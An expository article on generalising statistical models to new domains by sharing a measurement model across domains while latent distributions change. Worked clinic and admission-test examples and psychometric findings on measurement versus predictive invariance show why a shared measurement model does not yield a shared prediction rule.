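# Generalising to new domains with a shared measurement model and changing latent distributions

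## Domains, distribution shift and measurement models

Generalising to a new domain means making a statistical model work on data from a source that supplied none of its training data, such as a different hospital, country or make of camera. Models often perform worse on such data. One explanation, which also suggests how the problem might be prevented, is that hidden states of the world, such as how ill patients are or what citizens believe, vary between domains, while the process that turns those states into records stays the same. That process includes how an illness shows up on an X-ray and how a belief shapes the answer to a survey question. If this is right, a model that keeps the two parts separate can reuse its description of the recording process in a new domain and has to re-estimate only how common the hidden states are there.

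A better-known line of research searches the recorded data, rather than hidden states, for features whose relation to the quantity of interest is the same in every domain. Both approaches use terms from machine learning, psychometrics (the statistics of psychological and educational tests) and the theory of causation.

### Domains and distribution shift

A *domain*, or *environment*, is a setting whose data come from one probability distribution. For example, a domain can be a hospital, or one hospital in a particular year. We write x for the inputs to a model (an X-ray, a set of questionnaire answers), y for the label it has to predict, and p^e(x, y) for their joint distribution in domain e. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on.

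A change in the data creates a new domain only when the data-generating process changes. Napoli and Borin (2026) make this point in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, which uses phone sensors to recognise activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs. Converting a signal's units leaves the process unchanged, but a new user, device or position on the body changes it. Position on the body has a large effect. Moving the phone within a single study gave an average separation of 0.91 between datasets, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. Switching to another study, with different people and devices but the phone in roughly the same position, gave 0.78.

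*Ordinary training* means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the predictor f with the smallest average error on the training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. With data from several domains, ordinary training simply pools them. The average error on a large sample approximates the expected error on fresh data from the same distribution. It carries no guarantee for data from another one.

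The options for dealing with this depend on what data the new domain supplies. In *domain generalisation*, it supplies none before the model goes into use, for example when a company trains a model on scans from five hospitals and ships it to a sixth. In *domain adaptation*, the company also has some data from the sixth hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses "adaptation" only when these extra data are unlabelled, and lists labelled data from the new domain under transfer learning. Other authors use the word for both cases, and this wider sense is more convenient when the question is whether the new domain supplied any data at all.

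Neither task can be solved without assumptions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the pictures in the new domain look exactly like the old ones, but every "cat" now counts as a "dog" and vice versa. Unlabelled pictures from the new domain would not reveal the change. So every method has to assume that something stays the same, and methods differ in what that is.

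### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The usual classification comes from the two ways of splitting a joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) and p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y).

Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Suppose a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure is trained at a clinic with mostly young patients and used at one with mostly old patients. The second clinic has more seventy-year-olds, but a seventy-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk at both.

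Under *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier built in August from training data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. p(y|x) also changes, because a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak than in summer, so assuming covariate shift would be a mistake.

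*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a chest X-ray example. After 2020, radiologists might label certain hazy patches as COVID-19 pneumonia that they would earlier have attributed to bacteria, so the correct label for the same image changes. Some authors use the term only for a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. The imaging survey also uses it for a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays fixed, in problems where the label causes the inputs. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call this second case "anti-causal features shift" in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, and their example is a hospital whose scanners render the same disease differently.

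The direction of causation largely determines which assumption is plausible. Covariate shift suits problems where x causes y, such as when habits and age cause a disease. Label shift suits problems where y causes x, and Lipton and colleagues argue for it in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Both assumptions can hold when x determines y with certainty, because p(y|x) may then stay fixed even though y causes x.

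Real shifts tend to mix these types. The classification also has a deeper limit, which Butler and colleagues illustrate with an invented case. A model that predicts sepsis does well in the hospital that developed it and badly in another. Because the inputs have a different distribution there, the investigators try importance weighting, which counts training cases more heavily if they resemble the new hospital's patients. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would produce different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the monitors. The investigators could not have identified this problem from x and y alone, because neither includes the patients' actual condition.

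### Latent variables and measurement models

A *latent variable*, z, is an unobserved quantity that helps to produce the observations. Much of science deals with such quantities. Researchers who want to know a child's exposure to lead measure the lead in its baby teeth, to take an example from Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, a conference paper of 2003 that went online later. The *measurement model*, p(x|z), is the rule by which latent variables produce observations, noise included. The *latent distribution*, p^e(z), describes how common each value of z is in domain e. Nature first draws a z from the latent distribution and then an x from the measurement model, so the data in domain e follow

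p^e(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p^e(z) dz.

The integral averages the probability of observing x over every possible hidden state z, weighting each state by how common it is. When z can take only a few values, the integral becomes a sum.

The superscript e appears on both sides of the equation but not on p(x|z), because the approach assumes that p(x|z) is the same in every domain. This property is called *measurement invariance*, and a measurement model that has it is *shared*. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume measurement invariance for social surveys. Their domains include the countries of the World Values Survey, the latent variables represent cultural values, and the observations are people's answers. Because the latent variables are discrete, every country is a mixture of the same components in different proportions.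 Countries can differ in how many people hold a given set of values, but not in how people with those values answer the questionnaire, which is a strong assumption for a survey conducted in dozens of languages.

The same distinction applies to the medical cases. A hospital with sicker patients has a different latent distribution, p^e(z). If a nurse weighed and measured patients for the training data, a clinic that asks patients for their weight and height has a different measurement model, p(x|z).

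*Predictive invariance* means that the relation between the label y and some chosen features is the same in every domain. It is easily confused with measurement invariance, but it concerns predicting the label from observed features, whereas a measurement model describes how observations depend on the hidden state.

All of this concerns the true process behind the data. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) note that one can make such an assumption about the distribution whether or not one fits it with a neural network. They also warn that models with different internal workings can produce identical distributions of x. A network that reproduces the data well may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to z.

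### The linear factor model

The simplest measurement model with continuous variables is a straight line plus noise. For the j-th observed variable,

x_j = ν_j + λ_j z + ε_j.

The intercept ν_j is the expected value of x_j when z is zero. The loading λ_j is the change in x_j for each unit of z, and ε_j is noise with mean zero, independent of z and of the noise in the other variables. Suppose z is trust in government and x_j is the answer to a question on a numerical scale, with intercept 3 and loading 0.5. The mean answer is then 3 in a country where z averages 0 and 3.5 in a country where z averages 1, although nothing about the question has changed.

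The measurement model consists of the intercepts, loadings and noise. Psychometricians grade measurement invariance by which of these agree across groups. The distribution of z is free to vary. Since the noise terms are independent, two answers x_j and x_k correlate only through z, with covariance λ_j λ_k Var(z). Statisticians can use such covariances to learn about z even though it is unobserved. With several latent variables, z becomes a vector and the loadings become a matrix.

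Many textbooks leave out the intercept, as Moran and Aragam do. This is harmless in a single dataset, because one can subtract the mean first. But with several domains, subtracting each domain's own mean would remove the differences in average z as well as the intercept.

### Where measurement models come from

Factor analysis goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 explained people's scores on different tests by a common latent factor. For answers that are only right or wrong a straight line fits badly, and item response theory grew up to deal with them. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its modern form to a model that Frederic Lord published in 1952. Lord wrote the probability of a correct answer to item j as a function of latent ability θ,

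P(x_j = 1 | θ) = Φ(a_j(θ − b_j)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, b_j the difficulty of the item and a_j the steepness with which success rises with ability. This is again a p(x|z), with θ in the place of z.

Most such models also assume *local independence*, which means that, given θ, a person's answer to any item is independent of their answers to all the others. Sijtsma and Junker call this a strong condition. It can fail if people learn from the early questions in a long test, or if some items require special knowledge that θ doesn't include.

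Psychometricians usually specified in advance how the latent variables related to one another. In *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) aimed to recover both the latent variables and their causal relations from data. Moran and Aragam credit them with being the first to explicitly formulate the measurement model in the sense now used in machine learning. Silva and colleagues draw the latent and observed variables in one causal graph. The arrows into observed variables form the measurement model, and the arrows among latent variables form what they call the structural model. They also assume that no observed variable causes a latent one.

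### Causal graphs, interventions and mechanisms

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The *mechanism* of a variable is its conditional distribution given its direct causes, and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution:

p(z_1, …, z_K) = Π p(z_k | direct causes of z_k).

An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms from outside and leaves the rest unchanged. In an example from Moran and Aragam, z_2 depends on z_1, and z_3 equals −3z_1 + 3z_2 plus noise. If an experimenter sets z_2 to a chosen value, z_2 no longer depends on z_1. The equation for z_3 stays the same and uses the chosen value of z_2.

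A "soft" intervention replaces one conditional distribution with another, rather than fixing a variable to a value. Butler and colleagues describe a graph in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and lung cancer leads to weight loss. Suppose a health service widens its screening. Doctors now find some tumours earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so the mechanism for weight loss has changed but the one for lung cancer has not. Garg and colleagues treat each domain as the result of a few soft interventions. The hypothesis that a change of domain alters only a few mechanisms is called *sparse mechanism shift*. It is an empirical claim that does not follow from the definition of a mechanism.

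The measurement model is a mechanism too, that of x. A new scanner intervenes on it. An epidemic intervenes on the mechanism of z.

### Two clinics

For example, suppose two clinics use the same test for a disease. Let z be 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for those who do not, and let x be the test result, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The graph is a single arrow, z → x.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
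|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: share of patients with the disease | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity: chance of a positive result in a patient with the disease | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity: chance of a negative result in a patient without it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The measurement model consists of the test's sensitivity, p(x=1|z=1) = 0.9, and its specificity, p(x=0|z=0) = 0.8, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.2. The latent distribution is the prevalence, which is p^A(z=1) = 0.5 in clinic A and p^B(z=1) = 0.1 in clinic B. Clinic A could be a specialist centre that sees patients other doctors have already selected, and clinic B a general practice. We assume that the test is equally sensitive in both clinics, but patients in a real general practice tend to be at an earlier stage of illness, and a test may well miss more of the mild cases.

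The doctor in either clinic sees x and wants to know z. If clinic A later found out by other means which patients had the disease and trained a model on those records, z would be the label y, and using the model in clinic B would be a case of label shift.

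## The argument for sharing the measurement model across domains

In the two-clinic example, clinic B can take over the sensitivity and specificity that clinic A has measured, and only has to find out how common the disease is among its own patients. The general argument has the same shape, with any latent variable in place of the disease and a label y, such as death within 30 days, that depends on it. It rests on six premises:

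1. Domains differ only in the latent distribution, p^e(z).
2. The measurement model, p(x|z), also holds in the new domain.
3. The relation between latent state and label, p(y|z), is stable, and x and y are independent given z.
4. The training data determine the latent variables well enough for the prediction at hand.
5. The latent states of the new domain occurred in training, or the measurement function extrapolates to them.
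6. It is possible to learn something about the new domain's latent distribution.

If "domains" includes the new one, the first premise, read literally, implies the second. They are still worth separating, because training data can provide evidence against the first, but nobody can check the second until they have some data from the new domain.

### The resulting predictor

Let an asterisk mark the new domain. The prediction we want is p*(y|x), which equals p*(x, y) / p*(x). Since x and y are independent given z, the probability of seeing both in a patient with latent state z is p(x|z) p(y|z). Averaging over the states gives p*(x, y), and averaging p(x|z) alone gives p*(x). The predictor is therefore

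p*(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) p(x|z) p*(z) dz / ∫ p(x|z) p*(z) dz.

This is a weighted average of p(y|z). A state gets a large weight if it would often produce the record x and is common in the new domain. The only factor on the right with an asterisk is p*(z), so everything else can come from the old domains. The prediction for a given x still depends on p*(z).

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive a version for two hospitals whose patients belong to the same hidden subgroups u in different proportions:

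p*(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x) p*(u)/p(u).

The first two factors describe the old hospital, and the ratio corrects for how much more or less common each subgroup is in the new one. Moving to a third hospital requires new ratios but no retraining.

### Why mechanisms might change separately

The reasons to expect one factor of a joint distribution to change while the others stay fixed come from causation, not from probability theory alone. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out the *principle of independent causal mechanisms*, which holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous mechanisms. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. The variables themselves can still be dependent. An illness and an X-ray of it are strongly dependent, but how common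 the illness is has no bearing on how X-rays pass through a lung.

One of their arguments comes from vision. Walking around a chair changes the viewpoint but not the chair, and the brain relies on this to work out the chair's shape. The assumption fails in optical illusions that work from a single vantage point, but such coincidences are rare.

They also give an example with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and the stations of Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, because it reflects physics. If the same data are factored the other way, into p(temperature) and p(altitude|temperature), both terms differ between the countries. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) adds that ordinary actions don't change p(temperature) while leaving p(altitude|temperature)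 fixed, because both the choice of sites and the physics would have to change by amounts that happened to match.

Schölkopf and colleagues also state the principle without probabilities. They write each mechanism as a string of bits and compress it as far as possible. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately.

They present the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, which they limit to small changes in a distribution, as a consequence of the principle, but it does not follow from the principle alone. Independent mechanisms can all change at once, just as independent coins can all land heads. A new hospital can have different patients, a different scanner and different doctors, even if none of these changes caused the others. The principle allows mechanisms to change separately, but the claim that few of them change is an additional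 assumption.

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, formalise the hypothesis in a weak form, in which at least one mechanism changes between environments and at least one does not. Even this weak form can help identify causal direction. When one variable causes another, a change in either mechanism alters both terms of the reversed, non-causal factorisation, unless effects cancel exactly. So if only one mechanism changes, only the causal factorisation can explain the data with a single change. They acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify and remains a hypothesis. They also suggest that sparse shifts, if they exist, occur at a level of description between the microscopic laws of physics, which never change, and very simplified models, in which everything may seem to change because so many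 causes are missing.

The hypothesis has no content if every mechanism can change. Garg and colleagues note the same problem with their assumption that domains arise from interventions on a shared causal model. This assumption does not restrict the latent distributions if the interventions can change all the latent mechanisms. They therefore add a prior under which a given mechanism changes in a given domain with an average probability of 10%. This prior was not enough with finite data, because the model fitted noise by inferring many small, spurious shifts. They also had to rule out very small shifts, which amounts to assuming that noticeable shifts are sparse.

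Another limitation, which matters more for the argument here, is that sparsity does not determine *which* mechanism changes. A hospital that replaces its scanner and keeps its patients fits the hypothesis but breaks the second premise. The first premise fails if a survey organisation interviews people by telephone in one country and face to face in another, and people are less candid face to face. The second can fail even when the first appears to hold. If five training hospitals all use the same make of scanner, their data may show perfect measurement invariance, but a sixth hospital may use another make. Support for the second premise comes from knowing how people collect the data, and the premise often fails in practice.

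### Dense shifts

Some statisticians doubt that real shifts are sparse. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) propose that domains often differ through many small, random changes across the whole distribution. Their motivating example is a replication study, where a second team follows the same protocol but deviates from it in countless unintended ways. They model each domain as a common distribution in which every region is randomly given slightly more or less weight, with correlated weights for related domains. Under such shifts, there may be no invariant representation.

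Their evidence includes gene-expression data from 450 donors and 44 tissues, with each tissue as a domain. They compared the covariances of 1,000 random pairs of genes across tissues. For some tissues the covariances fell close to a straight line, as their model predicts (R² of 0.71 in one comparison), but for others there was hardly any relation (0.02). They also predicted incomes in Texas and Washington state from data on California and Puerto Rico. Giving each source a single weight kept errors low after they added the Puerto Rican data, and was more robust than weighting individuals under an assumption of covariate shift.

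Both findings are good evidence against assuming that p(y|x) stays fixed, but they are weaker evidence against a shared measurement model because they concern observed variables. If one latent variable affects thousands of genes, a change in its distribution alone will move thousands of covariances. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about images, where moving the camera is one change to the underlying state and may alter every pixel. Small random changes in p(x|z) itself would threaten the argument, and data on x alone may not distinguish these from changes in p(z).

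### The label and its relation to the latent state

The two halves of the third premise can fail separately. If the new hospital has a better treatment, equally ill patients die less often there, so p(y|z) has changed. Unlabelled X-rays taken before treatment would not reveal this. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) lets the label mechanism shift between domains, along with the mechanisms of the latent variables.

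The independence of x and y given z fails if the record affects the outcome, for example because doctors operate when an X-ray looks alarming. It also fails if the X-ray shows something relevant that z leaves out, such as the patient's age. The formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping x in the term p(y|x, u), but it requires estimating a separate prediction rule for every subgroup, and each rule has to be stable.

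A shared measurement model can also fail, less obviously, when z is defined too coarsely. Suppose z records only whether a patient has pneumonia, while bacterial and viral pneumonia have different death rates. Hospitals with different mixtures of the two will then have different values of p(y|z), even if each type's death rate is the same at every hospital. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a similar example for summaries of observed features. The label depends on a list of yes-or-no features in the same way everywhere, and only the distribution of the features varies. No single rule for predicting the label from just the number of features present is correct in every domain. For example, if one symptom alone gives a risk of 0.1 and another alone gives a risk of 0.7, the average risk among patients with exactly one of them can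 be anywhere between the two, depending on how many patients have each symptom. Whether p(y|z) is stable therefore depends on the choice of z, and it can be stable for a detailed description of patients but not for a simpler one.

### What the data have to reveal

The fourth premise doesn't require full knowledge of the latent variables. A model may number the hidden subgroups in any order, since the formula sums over all of them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that their predictor is recoverable despite this ambiguity. Their proof requires extra variables in the training hospital: a proxy for the subgroup, such as the region where a patient lives, and "concepts" that link x to y, such as a physician's summary. Under what conditions several domains determine the latent variables without these extra variables is a separate, large question.

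Problems arise when two latent states look alike but have different consequences. Imagine two forms of a disease that produce identical X-rays, one with a death rate of 5% and the other of 30%. Unlabelled X-rays from a new hospital would show how common the two forms are together, but not the proportion of each. The predicted death rate for a patient with such an X-ray could then be anything from 5% to 30%. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its theory by assuming that two values of the latent cause of y can produce the same x only if they give the same probabilities for y.

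*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) tries to require less. It uses a proxy that gives indirect information about the latent variable, and groups together the latent values that the proxy cannot distinguish. For example, an expert who inspects drones may give the same rating to manufacturers of somewhat different quality. The target predictor can still be unique if the training domains mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. More precisely, a matrix with one row per domain and one column per group must have linearly independent columns, so there must be at least as many domains as groups. The proof also assumes that latent values within a group do not differ in ways that matter for the outcome. This assumption rules out the two forms of the disease above, and we cannot test it directly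 because the groups are hidden.

The sixth premise is easiest to see in the two clinics. If a share π of clinic B's patients has the disease, the expected share of positive tests is

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π.

If 27% of tests come back positive, Clinic B estimates its prevalence π as 0.1 without any confirmed diagnoses. With 100 patients, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, which is large next to a prevalence of 10%. With 1,000 patients, it falls to 2 points. The factor 0.7 is the difference between the test's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. If the two rates were equal, the share of positive tests would carry no information about prevalence.

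The method also fails if there are too many latent states for the observations. With healthy, mildly ill and severely ill patients, a yes-or-no test gives one equation for two unknown proportions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore require x to have at least as many possible values as there are subgroups, and the resulting equations to be independent. In domain generalisation, one also has to take p*(z) from elsewhere, such as a published prevalence, or guess that the new domain resembles the average of the old ones.

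### Latent states that training did not cover

The fifth premise is about *support*, the set of latent states that occur with positive probability. Suppose the states are discrete, and the training countries contain three types of respondent while the new country has a fourth. The training data then provide no estimate of p(x|z) for the fourth type, so a fitted model will distribute these people among the three known types and get the proportions wrong. Sometimes the failure is detectable because no mixture of the known types reproduces the new country's answers, but not always. In the reweighting formula above, the ratio p*(u)/p(u) would require dividing by zero, a case that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues exclude by assumption.

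States that are merely rare in training cause a milder form of the same problem. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures it by the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in the new distribution, among events that are reasonably common in the new one. If a condition affects 10% of the new patients but affected 0.1% of the old ones, this ratio is at most 0.01. A guarantee is possible as long as the ratio is above zero. The paper concedes that this leaves out most cases of practical interest, in which the new data may include points that never occurred in training.

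For continuous latent variables, predictions outside the training range depend on the assumed shape of the measurement function. The earlier survey question about trust in government has intercept 3 and loading 0.5. If everyone in the training countries has a z between −1 and 1 and the function is a straight line, the training data determine the whole line, and a person with z = 3 has an expected answer of 4.5. But a curve that follows the line up to z = 1 and then levels off would fit the same data just as well and give an expected answer of 3.5. On a scale that ends at 5, some levelling off is inevitable, since the line reaches 5.5 at z = 5. A wrong choice of curve also distorts the estimate of p*(z), because the model uses the same function in reverse to infer latent states from answers.

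A linear model extrapolates because someone assumed linearity, and training data cannot confirm that assumption outside their own range. Vuong and colleagues assume instead that the training domains together cover every value of the latent cause of y. They point to earlier work showing that generalisation can be impossible without such overlap, even in a simple linear setting. This is consistent with the survey example because classification is harder than fitting a line to numbers. A boundary between two classes can usually tilt a little without misclassifying any training example, but the tilted boundary classifies some points far from the data differently. Vuong and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks trained by gradient descent fail to approximate many nonlinear functions beyond the range of the training data.

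von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, show what a positive result can look like. They want to predict gene activity in cells with two genes switched off, using data from unmodified cells and from cells with one gene switched off. In their model, each intervention adds a fixed vector to the cell's latent state, and an unknown nonlinear function, the same in all experiments, turns latent states into measurements. They prove that the data determine the effect of any new combination of interventions already seen. The proof requires a Gaussian latent distribution, a smooth, invertible measurement function without noise, a known number of latent dimensions, and sufficiently varied interventions.

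The function can be nonlinear here because a Gaussian variable has positive density everywhere. With unlimited data, training would cover every latent value, and a new experiment changes only how common each value is. The model therefore extrapolates to a new latent distribution, but not to latent values outside the support. The theorem also doesn't cover a gene that nobody has switched off before. Even if its effect equalled the sum of two known effects, we couldn't tell from its label. On real gene data, the neural network based on this theory did better than earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as its linear counterpart.

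Real departures from the support may also be harmless if they are confined to a part of z that doesn't determine the label. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the latent state into a part c, which determines the label and stays within the training range, and a part s, which may leave it. For a picture of a cow, c is the animal and s might be the background. If s affects few enough of the pixels, c is recoverable however far s moves from the training range, so a cow can be recognised even on the moon. If s affects all the pixels, as a change of camera angle does, s has to stay close to the training range and the classes have to be clearly distinct. For example, a cat seen from behind may look like another animal. If all of z leaves the training range, or if the label depends on s, extrapolation is impossible without further assumptions.

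### What sharing saves

When the premises hold, the gain is easy to count. Suppose a survey asks ten yes-or-no questions in twenty countries, and the answers depend on three binary latent variables, which have 2³ = 8 joint states. With local independence, the measurement model has 80 parameters, one for the probability of a "yes" to each question in each state. The latent distribution has 7, because the eight state probabilities sum to one.

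| | Measurement parameters | Latent parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate models | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 1,740 |
| One shared measurement model | 80 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 220 |

A twenty-first country adds 87 parameters in the first case and 7 in the second.

Sharing the measurement model leaves fewer parameters to estimate, so there is more data for each. Suppose there are 20 countries with 500 respondents each, and 5% of the respondents in each country are in a particular latent state. A separate model for one country must estimate how people in that state answer a question from only 25 people, so the standard error can be as large as 10 percentage points. The shared model uses all 500 people in that state, which reduces the maximum to about 2 points. Real errors would be larger in both cases because each person's state is unobserved.

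Sparse shifts reduce the number of new parameters further. Let z_1 cause z_2, and let both cause z_3. Since z_1 has no latent causes, its mechanism is a single probability. The mechanism of z_2 has two, one for each value of z_1, and that of z_3 has four, which again makes 7. A new country needs 1 new parameter if it differs only in the mechanism of z_1, and 4 if it differs only in that of z_3. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, since a non-causal factorisation would need refitting as a whole. The reduction assumes that one knows, or can find out, which mechanism changed.

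Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, turn the same idea into a method for new domains with only a few labelled examples. Their example is diseases that develop in the same way across regions where people live differently. In their model, a shared invertible function produces inputs and label together from independent latent components. They estimate the function from the old domains and apply its inverse to the new examples to obtain their components. They then recombine these components in every possible way, which gives 10³ = 1,000 combinations for ten examples with three components each, and use the function to turn the combinations into artificial examples.

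If the estimated function is exactly right, averaging a predictor's loss over the artificial examples gives the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of the predictor's error. Any error in the function adds a term to the bound on the final predictor's excess error. This term grows with the error in the function, and more examples from the new domain do not shrink it.

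## Why a shared measurement model does not give a shared prediction rule

The two clinics run the same test with the same sensitivity and specificity, but the probability that a patient who tests positive is ill differs between them. Of 1,000 patients at clinic A, 450 are ill and test positive, and 100 are healthy and test positive, so the probability is 450/550, or 0.82. At clinic B the corresponding numbers are 90 and 180, so the probability is 0.33. A model that had learned clinic A's rule would predict about 221 ill patients among clinic B's 270 positive results, but only 90 are ill.

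Measurement invariance holds in this example, because p(x|z) is the same in both clinics. Predictive invariance fails, and Bayes' rule shows why:

p^e(z|x) = p(x|z) p^e(z) / p^e(x).

Predicting z from x depends on how common each value of z is in the domain, as well as on p(x|z). If the measurement is noisy and the latent distributions differ, domains with the same p(x|z) usually need different prediction rules.

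### The slope of a noisy predictor

Suppose an admission test x and later grades y both reflect a student's ability z:

x = z + ε_x,  y = z + ε_y.

The noise terms are independent of z and of each other, and all the variables have mean zero. The straight line that predicts y from x with the smallest squared error has slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Since x and y covary only through z, their covariance is Var(z). The variance of x is Var(z) plus the variance of its noise, σ². This gives

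slope = Var(z) / (Var(z) + σ²).

When students differ little in ability, a high score is largely luck and the best prediction stays close to the average, but a high score is stronger evidence of ability when they differ a lot.

Let σ² be 1 in every domain. In a domain with Var(z) = 1 the slope is 0.5, and in a domain with Var(z) = 4 it is 0.8. Using the first domain's slope in the second adds (0.8 − 0.5)² × Var(x) = 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 to the mean squared error. If the noise in y also has variance 1, the error rises by a quarter, from 1.80 to 2.25. Pooling equal amounts of data from both domains gives a slope of 5/7, or about 0.71, which is not the correct slope for either domain.

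A difference in means also changes the best prediction rule. If Var(z) is 1 in both domains but the average ability μ differs, the best prediction in each domain is 0.5μ + 0.5x. Two students with the same score, one from a domain where μ is 0 and the other from a domain where μ is 1, should get predictions half a point apart.

By the same formula, keeping the slope at 0.5 in the domain with Var(z) = 4 would require the test to have a noise variance of 4 there, so a shared prediction rule would require a different measurement model. A method that searches for features with a stable relation to the label, such as invariant risk minimisation, would have to discard x, although x is the only evidence about z.

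More flexible models have the same problem. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained neural networks with over 4,000 parameters to predict y = 2z from noisy readings of z. Their predictions followed the slope formula closely. For each unit of the true y, the predictions rose by about half a unit when the noise was as large as the spread of z, and by about 0.9 when it was a third as large. Penalising large weights made no difference. More data cannot help either, because the shallow slope gives the best predictions available from noisy readings.

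Ting, an astronomer, wants to avoid underestimating extreme values and so treats the shallow slope as a bias. Ting corrects it by estimating the true input of every training example together with the network's weights, which brings the slope back to about 1. This recovers the relation between y and z, which can carry over to other domains. But in the admission example, applying that relation directly to a noisy x, with a slope of 1 instead of the correct slope for each domain, adds 0.5 to the squared error in the first domain and 0.2 in the second. The old slope adds 0.45 in the second domain, so a slope of 1 is still an improvement there.

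### Test bias and Millsap's results

Psychologists ran into this conflict while arguing about whether tests are biased. Under an influential definition from 1968, a test is unbiased if the regression of some later outcome, such as grades, on the test score is the same in every group. The main competing definition is measurement invariance. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, suspect that the two definitions coexisted for so long because many people thought they described nearly the same property. They trace the confusion to treating the outcome as if it were the ability itself, and to assuming that if the regression of y on x is the same in two groups, the regression of x on y must be too.

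As Borsboom and colleagues report, the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 and 2007 that under the common factor model the two properties are inconsistent when groups differ on the latent variable, except in some esoteric cases. In *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, a thesis Millsap supervised, Olivera Aguilar (2010) states that if the loadings, intercepts and noise variances are the same in all groups, the regression slopes are the same only if the latent variances are too. This condition comes from the earlier slope formula with loadings added.

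Millsap showed in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) that if the measurement model and the regression slopes are both invariant, the group with the higher latent mean also has the higher intercept. A single rule for everyone will then predict grades that are too low for that group and too high for the other.

Studies of cognitive tests often find this pattern, with predictions that are too high for lower-scoring minority groups. Some psychologists have concluded that the tests favour these groups, but Borsboom and colleagues point out that reversing the regression can support the opposite conclusion from the same data. In the admission example, the test treats equally able students alike. Suppose the two domains have average abilities of 0 and 1, and all the variances are 1. Among students with the same test score, those from the lower-ability domain get grades half a point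 lower on average, so the test seems to favour them. Among students with the same grades, those from the lower-ability domain have test scores half a point lower on average, so the test seems to be biased against them.

One could make the prediction rules agree by subtracting a point from every score in the lower domain. This would satisfy the 1968 definition, though nobody would call it removing bias. Borsboom and colleagues take a more realistic example from Millsap, in which adding items biased against the lower-scoring group makes a test predictively invariant.

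These results had little influence at first. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complains that the American professional standards for testing, published two years after Millsap's 1997 paper, still described equal regressions as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. Borsboom argues that equal regressions are a reason to suspect measurement bias if groups differ in latent means.

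The theorem allows both properties to fail, and this seems to be common in practice. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, examined SAT scores and first-year grades at 176 American colleges and universities. They rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics test in 74.5% of comparisons between Black and White students and 29.9% of those between Hispanic and White students. At the same latent ability, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than White students on average, and Hispanic students 0.19 lower. The writing test showed no such problem. These results assume that the critical-reading test was invariant, because the model needs one fixed point of comparison.

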